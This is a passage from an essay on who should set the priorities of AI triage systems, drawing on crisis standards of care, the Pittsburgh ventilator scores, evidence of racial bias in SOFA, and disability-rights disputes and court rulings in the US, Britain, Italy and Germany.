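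Cohn and colleagues warn that matching an AI to one person could amplify that person's biases, such as a strong preference for quality of life that pushes patients with severe disabilities down the list. They propose keeping personal profiles within limits set by military doctrine or ethical standards. This restriction is sensible, but it means medics would adjust the AI only within a range that someone else had approved, and their trust in it could not determine where the limits should be.

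Shared priorities are also only part of what makes delegation reasonable. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that a person deciding whether to delegate should weigh an AI's values against its accuracy and its "reach" (the actions available to it). Trusting an AI with any problem at all would require near-perfect agreement on values and complete confidence in its beliefs, which people can rarely have.

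The helicopter example shows that accuracy can matter more than agreement. Suppose a medic cares only about survival gain and can choose between two AIs. The first shares her priority but wrongly estimates the gains of both the attacker and the bystander at below 0.30, so it sends the soldier. The second estimates every gain correctly but subtracts 0.08 for blame, so it sends the bystander. By her own standard, the first AI loses 0.20 expected survivors and the second loses 0.05, so she should prefer the second even though it disagrees with her about blame. The first AI would do better in some cases with different numbers, so she can't decide from the alignment score alone.

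### An AI that nobody uses

The best reply on behalf of the medics is that even a perfectly fair profile saves no one if they switch the AI off, so the army should accept some variation between medics to get the AI used. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026) makes a related argument about military AI in general, that armed forces should pay more attention to how well a system fits the people who work with it and less to the reliability of the model alone.

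Whether the reply succeeds depends on how often medics use each AI, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that, compared with medics working alone, an AI with a shared profile saves ten more people per hundred incidents in which medics use it. An AI matched to each medic saves eight more, because some medics favor their own unit. If medics use the matched AI in 85% of incidents and the shared one in 60%, the matched AI saves 6.8 extra people per hundred incidents and the shared one saves 6. If use of the matched AI stays at 85%, the shared AI saves more people once medics use it in over 68% of incidents.

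The reply therefore depends on how much less medics would use an AI with a shared profile, which the program's experiments do not measure. They compared an AI matched to the participant with one chosen to be as different as possible and one with no target. They did not test an AI that follows a published standard that medics know their colleagues also follow. Medics already work with triage protocols they did not write, and the research by Borders and colleagues mentioned earlier suggests that they tolerate differences within a professional range. Medics might accept a shared profile more readily than a stranger's unexplained choices, particularly if they had helped to write it.

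More use does not guarantee better care either. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on AI tools for clinicians and found that they sometimes improve decisions and sometimes do not, often for unclear reasons. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) criticizes judging such tools by how much clinicians trust, accept or rely on them, and observes that many designs disappoint outside the laboratory. Kitware nonetheless calls trust the "central metric" of DARPA's effort to increase delegation. A program that pursues a higher rate of delegation will count every refusal as a failure. That includes the refusal of a medic who rejects an AI because it puts her own unit first, even though her refusal may be the only way to get the bystander onto the helicopter.

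The reply does show that whoever sets the profile has to find out whether medics will use it. A useful experiment would offer medics two systems, one matched to their own priorities and one that follows a published shared profile. The researchers would tell them that both are AI and who set each profile, let them reject both, and compare how simulated casualties fared. If medics delegated to the shared profile nearly as often as to the matched one, there would be little practical reason to give each medic a separate profile. If many refused it, the army would have to persuade them or decide how much unequal treatment it could justify to the casualties to get wider use.

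## The institution and its protocol

Hospitals and health departments already write shared rules for disasters, called crisis standards of care. Most of these rules concern ventilators and intensive-care beds, but they are the fullest example of institutions deciding in advance who should get scarce care first.

### Who writes the rules and who declares a crisis

During the influenza pandemic of 2009, the US health department asked the Institute of Medicine (2009), an advisory body, how care should change in a disaster. The institute's committee included a formal declaration by a state government in its definition of crisis standards of care. The declaration gives clinicians specific legal powers and protections when they allocate scarce treatment. The committee recommended that state health departments write the standards with local authorities, after consulting clinicians and the public,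 and that neighboring states keep their rules consistent. Under crisis standards, clinicians may give a treatment to the patients most likely to benefit, but they remain bound by professional and legal standards.

The committee's second report, the Institute of Medicine's *Crisis Standards of Care* (2012), is a planning manual with separate volumes for governments, ambulance services, hospitals and care outside hospitals. It advises states to check before a disaster whether their laws protect health workers well enough. It also allows no excuse for careless decisions or willful misconduct.

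The Minnesota Department of Health's *Contingency Conditions and Crisis Standards of Care* (2026) describes how the state wrote its rules between 2015 and 2017. University ethicists drafted the ethical part with advice from a group that included clergy, tribal coordinators and health administrators. The department's lawyers wrote the legal part, and ambulance and hospital staff advised on the rest. Hospitals write plans too. Orlando Health's *Crisis (Altered) Standards of Care/Allocation of Scarce Resources Plan* (2024) came from its nursing, pharmacy, supply, legal, ethics and emergency staff, among others.

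The power to declare a crisis usually lies with authorities above the institution. The *Crisis Standards of Care Plan* (2018) from Colorado's health department (CDPHE) takes effect only after a declaration by the governor. Alaska's health department activated its crisis standards in September 2021 by adding to an existing emergency order, according to *Alaska enacts crisis standards of care* in Becker's Hospital Review.

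During the COVID-19 pandemic, nine states declared crisis standards of care and 42, including the District of Columbia, did not, although at least 39 of the 42 had crisis conditions at times, according to ASPR TRACIE's *Crisis Standards of Care during COVID-19* (2022). In 11 states, hospitals or a hospital association made their own declaration, with no clear benefit beyond public awareness. Twelve states gave clinicians specific legal relief, such as protection from lawsuits, but most added no legal protection. ASPR TRACIE concludes that the lack of protection "essentially precludes any structured triage", because a court could intervene in any decision or a patient could sue over it.

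States are still revising their plans. ASPR TRACIE's summary, reviewed in March 2026, still calls for an update to the national framework. Illinois took comments on a new plan until February 2026, according to the state hospital association's notice, *Illinois Crisis Standards of Care Plan* (IHA, 2026). Minnesota has revised parts of its framework and renamed it to cover contingency conditions as well as crises. A wider review of the state's pandemic response ended early for lack of funding, after 23 interviews in early 2025.

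### One ventilator and three patients

The University of Pittsburgh's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources During a Public Health Emergency* (2020) is a model policy for hospitals. Douglas White, a physician at the university, developed it from a framework that he, Bernard Lo and two colleagues had published in 2009. A hospital may use the policy only if critical care is overwhelmed, or soon will be, and a regional authority has declared an emergency.

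Everyone who would ordinarily qualify for intensive care remains eligible, whatever their age, disability or illness. A triage officer, a physician other than the patient's own, gives each patient a priority score. The officer adds a number based on the SOFA score, which measures how badly the patient's organs are failing, to one based on how long the patient would probably live after recovering. Patients with the lowest totals have the highest priority.

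| Points | SOFA score | Life expectancy after recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 6 | |
| 2 | 6 to 8 | Under five years |
| 3 | 9 to 11 | |
| 4 | 12 or more | Under one year |

Suppose three patients need one ventilator. An office worker aged 50 has a SOFA score of 7 and gets 2 points. A bus driver aged 35 has a SOFA score of 10 and gets 3 points. A retired teacher aged 68 also has a SOFA score of 10, but she will probably die of a chronic illness within about three years, which adds 2 points for a total of 5. The office worker gets the ventilator because 2 is the lowest total.

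The hospital may instead sort the totals into color groups, with 1 to 3 red, 4 to 5 orange and 6 to 8 yellow. The office worker and the bus driver are then tied in the red group. The first tie-breaker is age, in bands of 12–40, 41–60, 61–75 and over 75, so the bus driver gets the ventilator. If patients are still tied, the one with the lower raw score gets priority, and a lottery settles any remaining tie. White's policy calls both methods reasonable and leaves the choice to the hospital. It also recommends some priority for workers vital to the emergency response and lets hospitals decide how to apply it. This example omits that priority.

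The triage officer should finish the first assessment within 90 minutes, and the patient may get help with breathing in the meantime. At least twice a day, hospital leaders and triage officers decide which scores currently qualify for intensive care. A patient who gets a ventilator has it for a trial period whose length depends on the disease. The triage team reassesses the patient periodically and withdraws the ventilator if the patient gets substantially worse. Patients who don't get intensive care receive treatment for their symptoms, and the team reconsiders them every day.

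A family can appeal the first decision only if they believe the team miscalculated the score or misapplied a tie-breaker. Withdrawing a ventilator involves more clinical judgment, so an independent committee of at least three people hears appeals against withdrawal and decides by majority vote. Nobody can win either kind of appeal by objecting to the scoring rules.

A year later, the University of Pittsburgh's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources during a Public Health Emergency* (2021) changed those rules. It dropped the five-year criterion, so a patient likely to live three more years now ranks equally with one likely to live thirty. It recommended replacing SOFA with a more accurate predictor and assigned points by risk of death in hospital: 1 point below 25%, 2 from 25% to just under 50%, 3 from 50% to 75%, and 4 above 75%. It also subtracted one point for frontline essential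 workers, including bus drivers, and one for people from highly disadvantaged neighborhoods.

Suppose the office worker has a 30% risk of death, the other two patients each have a 60% risk, and the bus driver lives in a highly disadvantaged neighborhood.

| Patient | 2020 score | 2021 score |
|---|---|---|
| Office worker | 2 | 2 |
| Bus driver | 3 | 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 |
| Retired teacher | 3 + 2 = 5 | 3 |

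The bus driver now comes first even on raw scores, and the teacher moves from orange to red, although nobody's medical condition has changed. In decision-profile terms, the university removed one attribute, added two and gave each a value.

### Treating like cases alike

The argument for letting an institution set the profile starts from the problem that casualties had different chances under the two medics, one working days and the other nights. A protocol gives the bystander the same priority on both shifts.

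Uniformity alone doesn't make a rule fair. A rule that put every soldier ahead of every civilian would also be uniform. The Institute of Medicine accepts that fairness allows different treatment when it reflects appropriate differences between people, so somebody still has to decide which differences are appropriate.

An institution's protocol also makes decisions consistent only where that institution has authority. *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State* reviewed 26 state guidelines. Eleven had criteria that excluded some patients altogether, while Colorado, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania advised against such exclusions. Tie-breakers differ too. The *Israeli Position Paper* on triage during the pandemic resolves ties by medical considerations and then by first come, first served, while Pittsburgh would use age and a lottery.

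*Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators* applied New York's guideline and the original White and Lo framework to the same intensive-care admissions. One put 4.3% of them in the lowest priority group and the other put 8.9%, and they selected substantially different patients. A patient's chances would therefore depend on which guideline the hospital had adopted. That is still better than having them depend on who is on duty, because people can find out about a hospital's rule and challenge it. A larger institution can also reduce the variation. For example, an army could use one protocol for all its field hospitals.

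A developer's default profile would also treat like cases alike. Consistency is therefore a reason to prefer a shared profile to a personal one, but it doesn't show that the institution should write the shared one.

### Debate before the disaster

The institution has a better claim than the developer because it can argue about the rules in advance with the people who will have to live under them. The doctors at Memorial Medical Center improvised their rules in a flooded building, while Minnesota's planners had two years to develop theirs. The Pittsburgh revision also shows that an institution can correct a rule in response to criticism and new evidence.

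An institution that has the chance to debate a protocol may not do so before adopting it. *Prioritising 'already-scarce' intensive care unit resources in the midst of COVID-19* reports that South Africa's critical care society rapidly adopted the Pittsburgh guidelines because the pandemic was moving so fast. Critics then debated whether the guidelines suited the country. A hospital that buys an AI with a protocol already installed could make the same mistake more easily, since nobody would have to copy the document.

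Some American hospitals kept their protocols from their own staff. In *US Clinicians' Experiences and Perspectives on Resource Limitation and Patient Care*, Butler, Wong and colleagues (2020) interviewed a clinician who said the hospital had never shared its triage protocol with the medical staff as a whole. Another, appointed to a triage team, felt unable to tell close friends at the same hospital. Leaders may have feared alarm or hostile publicity, but debate gives a protocol little authority if few people have seen it. An institution that relies on debate for its authority to set an AI's decision profile has to publish that profile, including the numbers.

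### A committee away from the bedside

Under the University of Pittsburgh's policy, a triage team rather than the treating physicians makes the allocation decisions. The team consists of a triage officer and, where resources allow, a nurse and an administrator. The university intends this separation to make decisions more objective, avoid conflicting commitments and reduce clinicians' moral distress.

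The second reason is the most persuasive. A doctor who has promised to do her best for one patient can't also be neutral between that patient and another. If someone else allocates the ventilator, she can argue for her patient without wronging the other patient. Her patient can also be frank with her about his illness without worrying that she will use what he says to rank him.

The separation may also help protect the people who decide if someone challenges their decisions in court. *Operationalization of critical care triage during a pandemic surge* argues that following nationally agreed guidelines is strong evidence that a triage officer met the standard of care.

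Some planners whom Butler and colleagues interviewed wanted triage teams to know very little about each patient, to prevent bias. A critical care doctor on one team doubted this would work, because it is hard to judge how sick people are without reading their records and "laying eyes on them". Some clinicians said clear guidance eased their distress, but one who had to follow rules on scarce COVID-19 tests still expected to feel responsible for any harm.

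A medic working alone at a roadside has no colleagues to form a committee. An AI could take the committee's place by ranking casualties while the medic treats them, but only if its decision profile comes from a source other than the medic. If the army matches the AI to her, her loyalties and dislikes will still influence the ranking, so it won't be independent of the person giving treatment.

### Rationing without a declaration

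Butler and colleagues interviewed 61 clinicians in 15 states between April 9 and May 26, 2020. None reported that their hospital had formally moved to crisis care, so the triage teams had nothing to do. Yet some of the clinicians were already choosing who would get life-saving treatment.

Planners had concentrated on ventilators and beds, but the shortage was often of dialysis, which does the work of failing kidneys. In one intensive-care unit with five or six candidates, the staff dialyzed a 35-year-old with no other illnesses. At another hospital, doctors could dialyze only one of three patients, and the chief medical officer came on rounds and chose. The clinician who described the choice called it "pretty arbitrary". A third clinician faced several diabetic patients in their sixties with nearly identical test results, and chose by how short of oxygen they were, then by age and other illnesses.

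One clinician in the South repeatedly asked administrators for the triage plan. They said one existed but would not hand it over. The clinician then wrote a protocol and sent it to them, but never really got a response.

Most interviewees avoided the word "rationing". One explained that deciding a particular man was not going to survive counted as practicing medicine, but applying a committee's written criteria would go beyond that. The clinician gave the example of a rule against dialyzing people already on long-term dialysis, many of whom are Black. Putting such a rule in writing would require a public defense, which a doctor making the same choices one patient at a time might never have to give.

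The researchers recruited partly through personal contacts, and most participants worked at large academic hospitals, many on the Pacific coast, so the interviews can't show how common these practices were. But they illustrate how an institution can have an elaborate protocol and still leave the profile to whoever is on duty. The protocol applied only after a crisis was declared, and none was. For an AI, then, the power to decide when the protocol applies matters almost as much as the power to write it. If the software uses the institution's profile only in a declared crisis, its default profile will govern the shortages that occur before the declaration.

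### From the intensive-care unit to the roadside

The Pittsburgh policy allows 90 minutes for an assessment that a rescuer using START makes in about half a minute. A SOFA score requires blood tests. Staff can move a ventilator to another patient after a failed trial, but they can't reassign a helicopter seat once the helicopter leaves, and no review committee can meet before then.

The score also measures the wrong thing for the three casualties in the helicopter example. With evacuation, the soldier has a 20% risk of death, the attacker 30% and the bystander 40%. Under the 2021 rules, the soldier gets one point and the others get two each, if no other criterion applies. The soldier gets the seat, although this choice has the fewest expected survivors.

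This happens because the score, like any rule that favors the best prognosis, doesn't account for the chance of survival without treatment. A patient who can't breathe unaided is very unlikely to survive without a ventilator, so the chance of survival with one is nearly the same as the gain from treatment. But the wounded soldier has an even chance of living without the helicopter. An AI that applied the ventilator rule to the helicopter would appear to favor the medic's own unit, although nobody had given it an affiliation focus.

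Institutions can write rules for triage at the roadside. The Institute of Medicine devoted a volume to ambulance services, and Minnesota has a framework for them that includes decision tools and leaves regional services to work out further strategies. To decide who gets the helicopter seat, a protocol would have to do more than sort casualties by color tag. It could rank red-tagged casualties by estimated survival gain and hold a lottery when the gains are within ten percentage points of each other. The attacker and the bystander would then have equal chances of getting the seat, and the medic would not have to choose between them.

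### When an AI applies the protocol

Under the Pittsburgh policy, triage officers "should not use principles or beliefs that are not included in this document". A tired officer may break that rule without noticing, but software that calculates the score by arithmetic will follow it and produce the same total from the same inputs every time. This would remove some of the disagreement between raters described earlier.

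The inputs to the score can still reflect other priorities. White deliberately did not list the conditions that indicate a short life expectancy, because experts in disability rights advised him that clinicians might apply a list without looking at the individual. If a language model judges whether a patient's life expectancy is short, its default profile influences the score, even if the arithmetic that follows is exact.

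Software also exposes gaps that people fill without thinking. *Simulating crisis triage* turned versions of the Pittsburgh rules into a computer model. The policy sets no fixed interval for reassessment, so the model reassessed patients every three days. The 2021 document gives a range of 1 to 8 for the total, but a patient with one point who qualifies for both deductions scores −1, and the model had to allow for that. These details matter little in a simulation, but in a working system an engineer would settle them, and the institution might never know.

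Human officers also make quiet exceptions, and some of these are good. The 2021 policy forbids hospitals to take a ventilator from someone who was using it at home before falling ill, a rule the 2020 version lacked. Most triage officers would probably have left that ventilator alone even without the rule, but software following the reassessment rule exactly might have listed it as available. An institution that hands its protocol to an AI has to anticipate such cases or keep a person who can stop the decision.

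The clinicians in the interview study did more than make exceptions. Some shortened dialysis sessions so that more people could have one, which one clinician summed up as "Everybody gets a little bit of bad care." Others 3D-printed missing parts. An AI that only ranks patients would have chosen who went without treatment, when it was better to share the treatment or find more of it.

Exact compliance also does harm if the protocol is wrong. By 2021, the University of Pittsburgh had evidence that existing risk scores overestimated the risk of death for Black patients compared with white patients. Suppose a patient's true risk is 22% and the score estimates it at 27%. The patient gets two points instead of one, and so does every similar patient in every hospital that uses the software. Doctors who distrusted the score might have corrected some of these errors.

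It is uncertain how poorly the scores perform. *Proposed intensive care unit triage models lack predictive validity for hospital mortality* states its main finding in its title. *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* found moderate accuracy in 498 patients, but the score placed Black patients in the lowest priority group more often. In the study's simulation, allocating ventilators at random caused more deaths than using the score. An imperfect protocol can therefore be better than none and still harm the same group wherever it is used.

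An institution can correct shared software everywhere at once, but only after it finds the error. Pittsburgh published its revised score a year after the original, and a mass casualty incident may be over in an afternoon. The institution would therefore need to test the protocol beforehand on records of past casualties, as these researchers did with intensive-care patients. It would also need medics to record why they reject the AI's choices, so that the people who wrote the rule can learn about exceptions that once only the medics would have known about.

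## What the COVID-19 disputes showed about who may write the rules

Several triage rules that institutions had prepared for the COVID-19 pandemic changed because people outside those institutions objected. Disabled people and their organizations brought most of these disputes, and a group of doctors later brought another in Germany. The disputes were partly about the content of the rules and partly about whether the people who wrote them had the right to.

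### Disability complaints in the United States

In 2010, Alabama's health department adopted a ventilator plan that described people with severe intellectual disabilities, advanced dementia or severe brain injuries as possibly poor candidates for a ventilator. On March 24, 2020, the Alabama Disabilities Advocacy Program and The Arc, a national disability organization, complained about the plan to the civil rights office of the US health department. That office enforces laws against discrimination by recipients of federal health funding. Alabama had written newer guidelines in February, but the old plan was still online, so a hospital could easily have followed it by mistake.

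Four days after the complaint, the civil rights office published a national bulletin. It warned hospitals not to deny care because of stereotypes, assessments of quality of life, or judgments about a disabled or older person's worth. Alabama settled on April 8. It withdrew the 2010 plan and agreed not to read similar exclusions into the new guidelines. The office closed the case without deciding whether the state had broken the law, and the complainants never had to show that a hospital had refused anyone a ventilator.

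Advocates filed similar complaints about other states. Pennsylvania removed a list of conditions that had automatically lowered a patient's priority. Tennessee and Utah, which settled later in 2020, also accepted that triage teams may have to adjust a score that a disability has distorted.

Such a distortion can arise in SOFA, the measure of organ failure that many plans use. Its brain component is based on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which gives up to 4 points for opening the eyes, 5 for speech and 6 for movement. A fully alert man who has never been able to speak gets 4 + 1 + 6 = 11 instead of 15. SOFA treats an 11 as moderate brain failure and adds 2 points to his score, even though his inability to speak predates his illness.

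The civil rights office decided only which attributes could not count in a state's plan. It left the rest of the plan, including the scoring system, to the state and its clinicians.

In May 2024 the health department turned much of this into a binding rule under section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, the 1973 law against disability discrimination in federally funded programs. The rule, which took effect that July, forbids hospitals to deny or limit treatment based on stereotypes about a disability, a judgment that the patient would burden others, or a belief that a disabled person's life is worth less. Texas and 16 other states sued over the rule in September 2024, and in December 2025 the department proposed changing its treatment of gender dysphoria. Neither the lawsuit nor the proposal was mainly about triage, but both show that a later administration can rewrite a limit that exists only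 in a federal regulation.

### A neutral score with unequal errors

Anyone can read a plan that names dementia as a reason for refusal and challenge it. SOFA is harder to challenge because it uses measurements of the lungs, blood, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys, and does not include race.

*Equitably Allocating Resources during Crises* (Ashana, Anesi, Liu et al., 2021) compared predicted deaths with actual deaths among 113,158 patients at 27 hospitals. SOFA overestimated the risk of death for Black patients and underestimated it for white patients. It was also a mediocre predictor overall. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it assigned the higher risk to the one who died about 68% of the time, compared with 76% for LAPS2, a score based largely on laboratory tests. LAPS2 had the same racial bias, though its predictions were closer to the truth overall.

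The researchers then simulated crisis rules and found that these would have wrongly excluded 9.4% of all Black patients from the highest priority group. Leaving out creatinine, the blood test that SOFA uses for the kidneys, reduced the bias.

In a smaller study, *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* (2021), Tolchin, Oladele, Galusha and colleagues analyzed 2,320 patients in the Yale New Haven hospitals. Black patients had 1.49 times the odds of white patients of scoring 6 or more. If 15 of every 100 white patients scored that high, about 21 of every 100 Black patients would. This result is weaker evidence of an error in the score, since some of those patients may have been sicker when they arrived. But it shows that Black patients would have lost priority more often than white patients under rules that gave lower priority to people with high scores.

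Long-standing conditions can lower a patient's priority under the University of Pittsburgh's 2020 rules, in which more points mean lower priority. Suppose three patients are equally ill with pneumonia, which adds 7 points to each patient's SOFA score. One has no other condition, one has never been able to speak, and one has had kidney disease for years, with a usual creatinine level of 2.5 milligrams per deciliter.

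| Patient | Points from the pneumonia | Points from the older condition | SOFA score | Priority points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No other condition | 7 | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| Unable to speak | 7 | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| Kidney disease | 7 | 2 | 9 | 3 |

The first patient gets the only ventilator. The extra points given to the man who can't speak are entirely an error. Those given to the patient with kidney disease are partly an error, because damaged kidneys do lower the chance of surviving a severe infection, but stable kidney disease may lower it less than sudden kidney failure with the same test result. Chronic kidney disease is more common among Black Americans, so this kind of error affects them more often. Dropping creatinine from the score would help these patients, but the score would then miss sudden kidney failure in others.

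Doctors devised the SOFA score in the 1990s to describe how organs fail, and planners later adopted it for triage. Its formula had been public for more than twenty years, but publication alone did not expose the problem. Researchers found the problem by comparing scores with deaths in each group of patients. Institutions could then correct their own rules, as the University of Pittsburgh did in 2021.

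### Frailty and age in Britain and Italy

On March 20, 2020, NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance for England, told hospitals to assess every adult with the Clinical Frailty Scale. The scale runs from 1 (very fit) to 9 (terminally ill), mostly according to how much help a person needs in daily life. Doctors were to question whether intensive care was appropriate for anyone who scored 5 or more.

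The scale was designed for older people, in whom a growing need for help is often a sign of general decline. A woman of 30 with cerebral palsy who needs help to bathe could score 6 or 7 and still have a young adult's chance of surviving pneumonia. Disability charities objected and lawyers threatened to take NICE to court. On March 25, NICE told doctors to stop using the scale for people under 65, or for anyone with a stable long-term disability, a learning disability or autism, and to assess those patients individually. NICE corrected its own mistake within five days because people could read the guidance and say what was wrong with it.

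In April 2020 the Financial Times reported on a scoring tool, drafted for the National Health Service, that added up points for age, frailty and existing illnesses. Patients with more than eight points would usually not go to intensive care, and people in their early seventies could come close to that limit on age and ordinary frailty alone. NHS England never issued the tool as national guidance, so it is hard to know how much it influenced doctors who had seen a copy. If a doctor did use it to score a patient, that patient would have had no official rule to contest.

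SIAARTI, the Italian society for anesthesia and intensive care, published its recommendations on March 6, 2020, while hospitals in the north were filling up. The society wrote that an age limit for intensive care might eventually become necessary, and that the aim should be to save those with the best chance of survival and the most years of life ahead. It said it published the recommendations to make the criteria explicit and to take part of the burden of these decisions off individual doctors.

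Other bodies disputed both the criteria and the society's standing to set them. The federation of Italian medical boards insisted that its code of ethics came first. In April the National Bioethics Committee, which advises the government, concluded that clinical criteria should decide and that age, disability and social role should not be grounds for ranking patients. In January 2021 SIAARTI and the Italian society of legal medicine published new guidance that made age one element in a doctor's overall assessment, with no cutoff.

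SIAARTI had no mandate from parliament, but it deserves some credit for issuing recommendations. Hospitals needed guidance within days, and no public authority had supplied any. SIAARTI also published the recommendations under its own name, so its critics knew what to attack and whom to address.

### Germany's 2021 ruling

German doctors also relied on recommendations that DIVI, the German association for intensive care and emergency medicine, issued in March 2020 in consultation with seven other medical societies. Nine people complained to the country's highest court that parliament had left them unprotected. They feared doctors would count their disabilities as additional illnesses or as frailty and put them last.

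In its order of December 16, 2021, available in English as *Risks of disadvantages for persons with disabilities in triage situations* (2021), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled in favor of eight of the complainants. Germany's constitution forbids disadvantaging anyone because of a disability. The court held that the state must also protect disabled people from being disadvantaged by others, and that this general task becomes a specific duty to act when lives are at stake and the people at risk cannot protect themselves.

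The court then asked whether the risk was real. Expert bodies had told it that doctors often misjudge the quality of life of disabled people, usually without meaning to. DIVI's recommendations were not binding and rested on informal agreement among experts. They ruled out disability as a reason for low priority, but they listed frailty without defining it and referred to a frailty scale made for other purposes. The court accepted that a scale can speed up decisions and make them more consistent, but it objected, as British charities had, that people who need daily help can look frail on it.

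The court's order accepts the chance of surviving the present illness as a criterion because doctors can apply it without judging what a life is worth. A rule based on long-term survival, by contrast, would regularly put people with a shorter life expectancy last. It would also aim to maximize years of life, whereas the court wanted the decision to depend on the patient's survival. The same reasoning counts against the two points that the University of Pittsburgh's 2020 score added for the retired teacher with about three years to live.

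Parliament had to act as soon as possible, but it could choose how. It could lay down criteria, require several people to decide together, demand written records, or improve training. The court also told parliament to respect the need for speed in hospitals, and said that the attending doctors have final responsibility for a patient's medical evaluation.

The complainants argued that parliament must write the framework itself, since only a parliamentary procedure lets affected people influence the rules and only a statute allows a proper review afterwards. This is a good argument against leaving the matter to a medical society, which answers to its members. The court agreed that parliament had to act but did not require a statute containing criteria.

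### The 2022 statute and the doctors' complaint

Parliament responded in December 2022 with section 5c of the Infection Protection Act. According to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025), doctors could allocate intensive care only by a patient's current and short-term chance of survival, and had to disregard disability, age and frailty as such. Two doctors with at least two years' experience in intensive care had to examine the patients independently and agree. Doctors could not take a bed or ventilator away from one patient to give it to another. The law applied only if a communicable disease had at least partly caused the shortage, so it would not have covered a shortage caused by a train crash alone.

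Fourteen doctors complained to the same court with the support of the Marburger Bund, a doctors' union. They argued that the law violated their freedom of profession and conscience. BAGSO, a federation of older people's organizations, answered that the law was needed because stereotypes about age, disability and frailty can influence treatment.

The court ruled for the doctors in an order dated September 23, 2025, and published on November 4. According to the formal result in the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), section 5c is void and incompatible with Article 12(1) of the constitution, which protects the freedom to choose and practice a profession.

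Alpmann Schmidt's *Triage-Regelungen verfassungswidrig* (2026), a law journal article, reprints the main paragraphs of the order. The court held that professional freedom allows doctors to treat their patients individually according to the standards of medicine, without outside instructions on professional matters, and gives them discretion over whether and how to treat. Section 5c restricted that freedom because it prescribed how doctors should choose between patients.

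A restriction of this kind can be lawful, but only if the right legislature enacts it. In Germany the states make the laws unless the constitution gives a subject to the federal parliament. The federal government relied mainly on its power over "measures against" communicable diseases. The court read those words as covering measures that contain or prevent a disease. Triage rules do neither, because they only govern how doctors rank patients once there are too few beds. The federal power over public welfare did not cover them either. It was also not enough that a pandemic crosses state borders and that one national rule might be more practical.

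The complaint about conscience failed. As the Library of Congress explains, the court accepted that treatment decisions can affect a doctor's conscience, but these doctors had described their work in general rather than a particular decision. Two of the eight judges dissented from the decision to strike down the law.

The court found that the federal parliament lacked the power to pass section 5c, so it did not examine whether the content was acceptable, and it pointed out that the states could pass similar rules. Some doctors took the ruling to mean more than it did. *Besser spät als nie* (2025), an editorial in Hessisches Ärzteblatt for doctors in the state of Hesse, welcomes the ruling on the ground that no law can ever regulate triage, which the court did not hold.

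The order gives clinicians a weaker claim to set an AI's decision profile than its result suggests. It treats a doctor's judgment about patients as a freedom that needs protection, so a state cannot arbitrarily replace it with software. It does not give doctors final authority over which attributes may count.

### After the ruling

The 2021 duty to protect disabled patients still stands, but the law meant to fulfill it no longer exists. Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum for constitutional lawyers, published the criticism that the court had first faulted "the legislature" for doing nothing, then four years later told the same parliament that it was not the legislature responsible for this subject.

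Germany's 16 states may each write different triage rules. The German Disability Council (Deutscher Behindertenrat) warned in *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts zu Triage-Regelungen ist ein fatales Signal* (2025) that people feared their protection would depend on where they live. In a position paper published by Behindertenbeauftragter Bayern (2025), government disability commissioners called on the states to pass uniform rules quickly. They argued that doctors' professional freedom is limited by the constitutional ban on disadvantaging disabled people. The 2026 agenda of the state health ministers' conference (GMK) included a common approach to triage.

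The Deutscher Behindertenrat set out its own proposals in April 2026 in its *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts (BVerfG)*. The council wants disabled people's organizations to have at least as large a part in writing the rules as medical societies. It argues that the states may not delegate protection against discrimination to doctors, because providing it is not a medical skill. It also wants each hospital to have a trained representative who speaks for disabled patients when doctors allocate care.

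Two of the proposals would save fewer lives by the usual count, and reasonable people will disagree about them. The council wants to keep the ban on withdrawing treatment that still makes medical sense. Under this ban, a patient with a 10% chance of survival keeps the last bed even if a newcomer would have an 80% chance in it. A contributor to Verfassungsblog argued in January 2024 that the ban made the other triage rules practically irrelevant, presumably because a full hospital has few free beds left to allocate.

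The council would also forbid doctors to compare the chances of patients who all have a real prospect of surviving with treatment. The 2021 ruling does not require this. Under such a ban, the medic in the helicopter example could not use survival to choose among the three casualties, who would all probably survive if evacuated. The council names no other method. A lottery would give an average of 1.27 survivors, against 1.35 if the medic always sent the person who gains most, so it would lead to about eight more deaths in a hundred such incidents. But nobody's place would depend on a doctor's estimate that prejudice might have lowered.

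### Publication and challenge before use

An AI's decision profile could repeat all of these mistakes, and some would be harder to see. Alabama left an outdated plan on a website, and a published AI target could go out of date even faster because an army or hospital can change the target in seconds. The army or hospital therefore needs to keep a dated public record of which target is in force, as it would for a written protocol. Like the unpublished British tool, a profile that exists only in the software's settings may harm people who never know there was something to contest.

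The history of SOFA shows that outsiders need more than the published target. They also need the AI's error rates for different groups of casualties, and access to the system so that they can test it. For example, they could give it two descriptions of the same casualty that differ only in a disability with no effect on short-term survival. If the ranking changes, the profile contains a preference that nobody approved, or the model's medical estimates are wrong.

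These challenges have to come before the AI is used, because a casualty at the roadside has no time to appeal. The disputes offer a workable standard, since complainants in Alabama and Germany did not have to wait until a hospital refused somebody. The German court asked only for a real risk that the complainants would be disadvantaged, and a failed test of the kind just described would be good evidence of that risk.

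Who hears a challenge can also affect how quickly it is resolved. NICE changed its guidance in five days and Alabama settled in about two weeks, whereas the German dispute began in 2020 and the states were still being urged to legislate in 2026. A court may be the right place to settle a constitutional question, but an institution that uses a triage AI also needs somebody who can suspend an attribute the same week.

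### Limits that no institution may cross

Quality of life is the most awkward issue for existing triage AI. DARPA's program and the British trials both include it as an attribute, but the US civil rights office warned hospitals against judging patients by it, and the Deutscher Behindertenrat wants German law to forbid the practice outright.

Even a small weight can do harm. Suppose two civilians need the same helicopter seat. One uses a wheelchair and would gain 0.45 from evacuation, and the other would gain 0.42. If the AI adds 0.05 for a patient who will walk afterwards, the second civilian's score rises to 0.47 and the wheelchair user stays behind, although she would have gained more. Some medics have this preference, so researchers can reasonably measure it, but that does not justify giving it to an AI.

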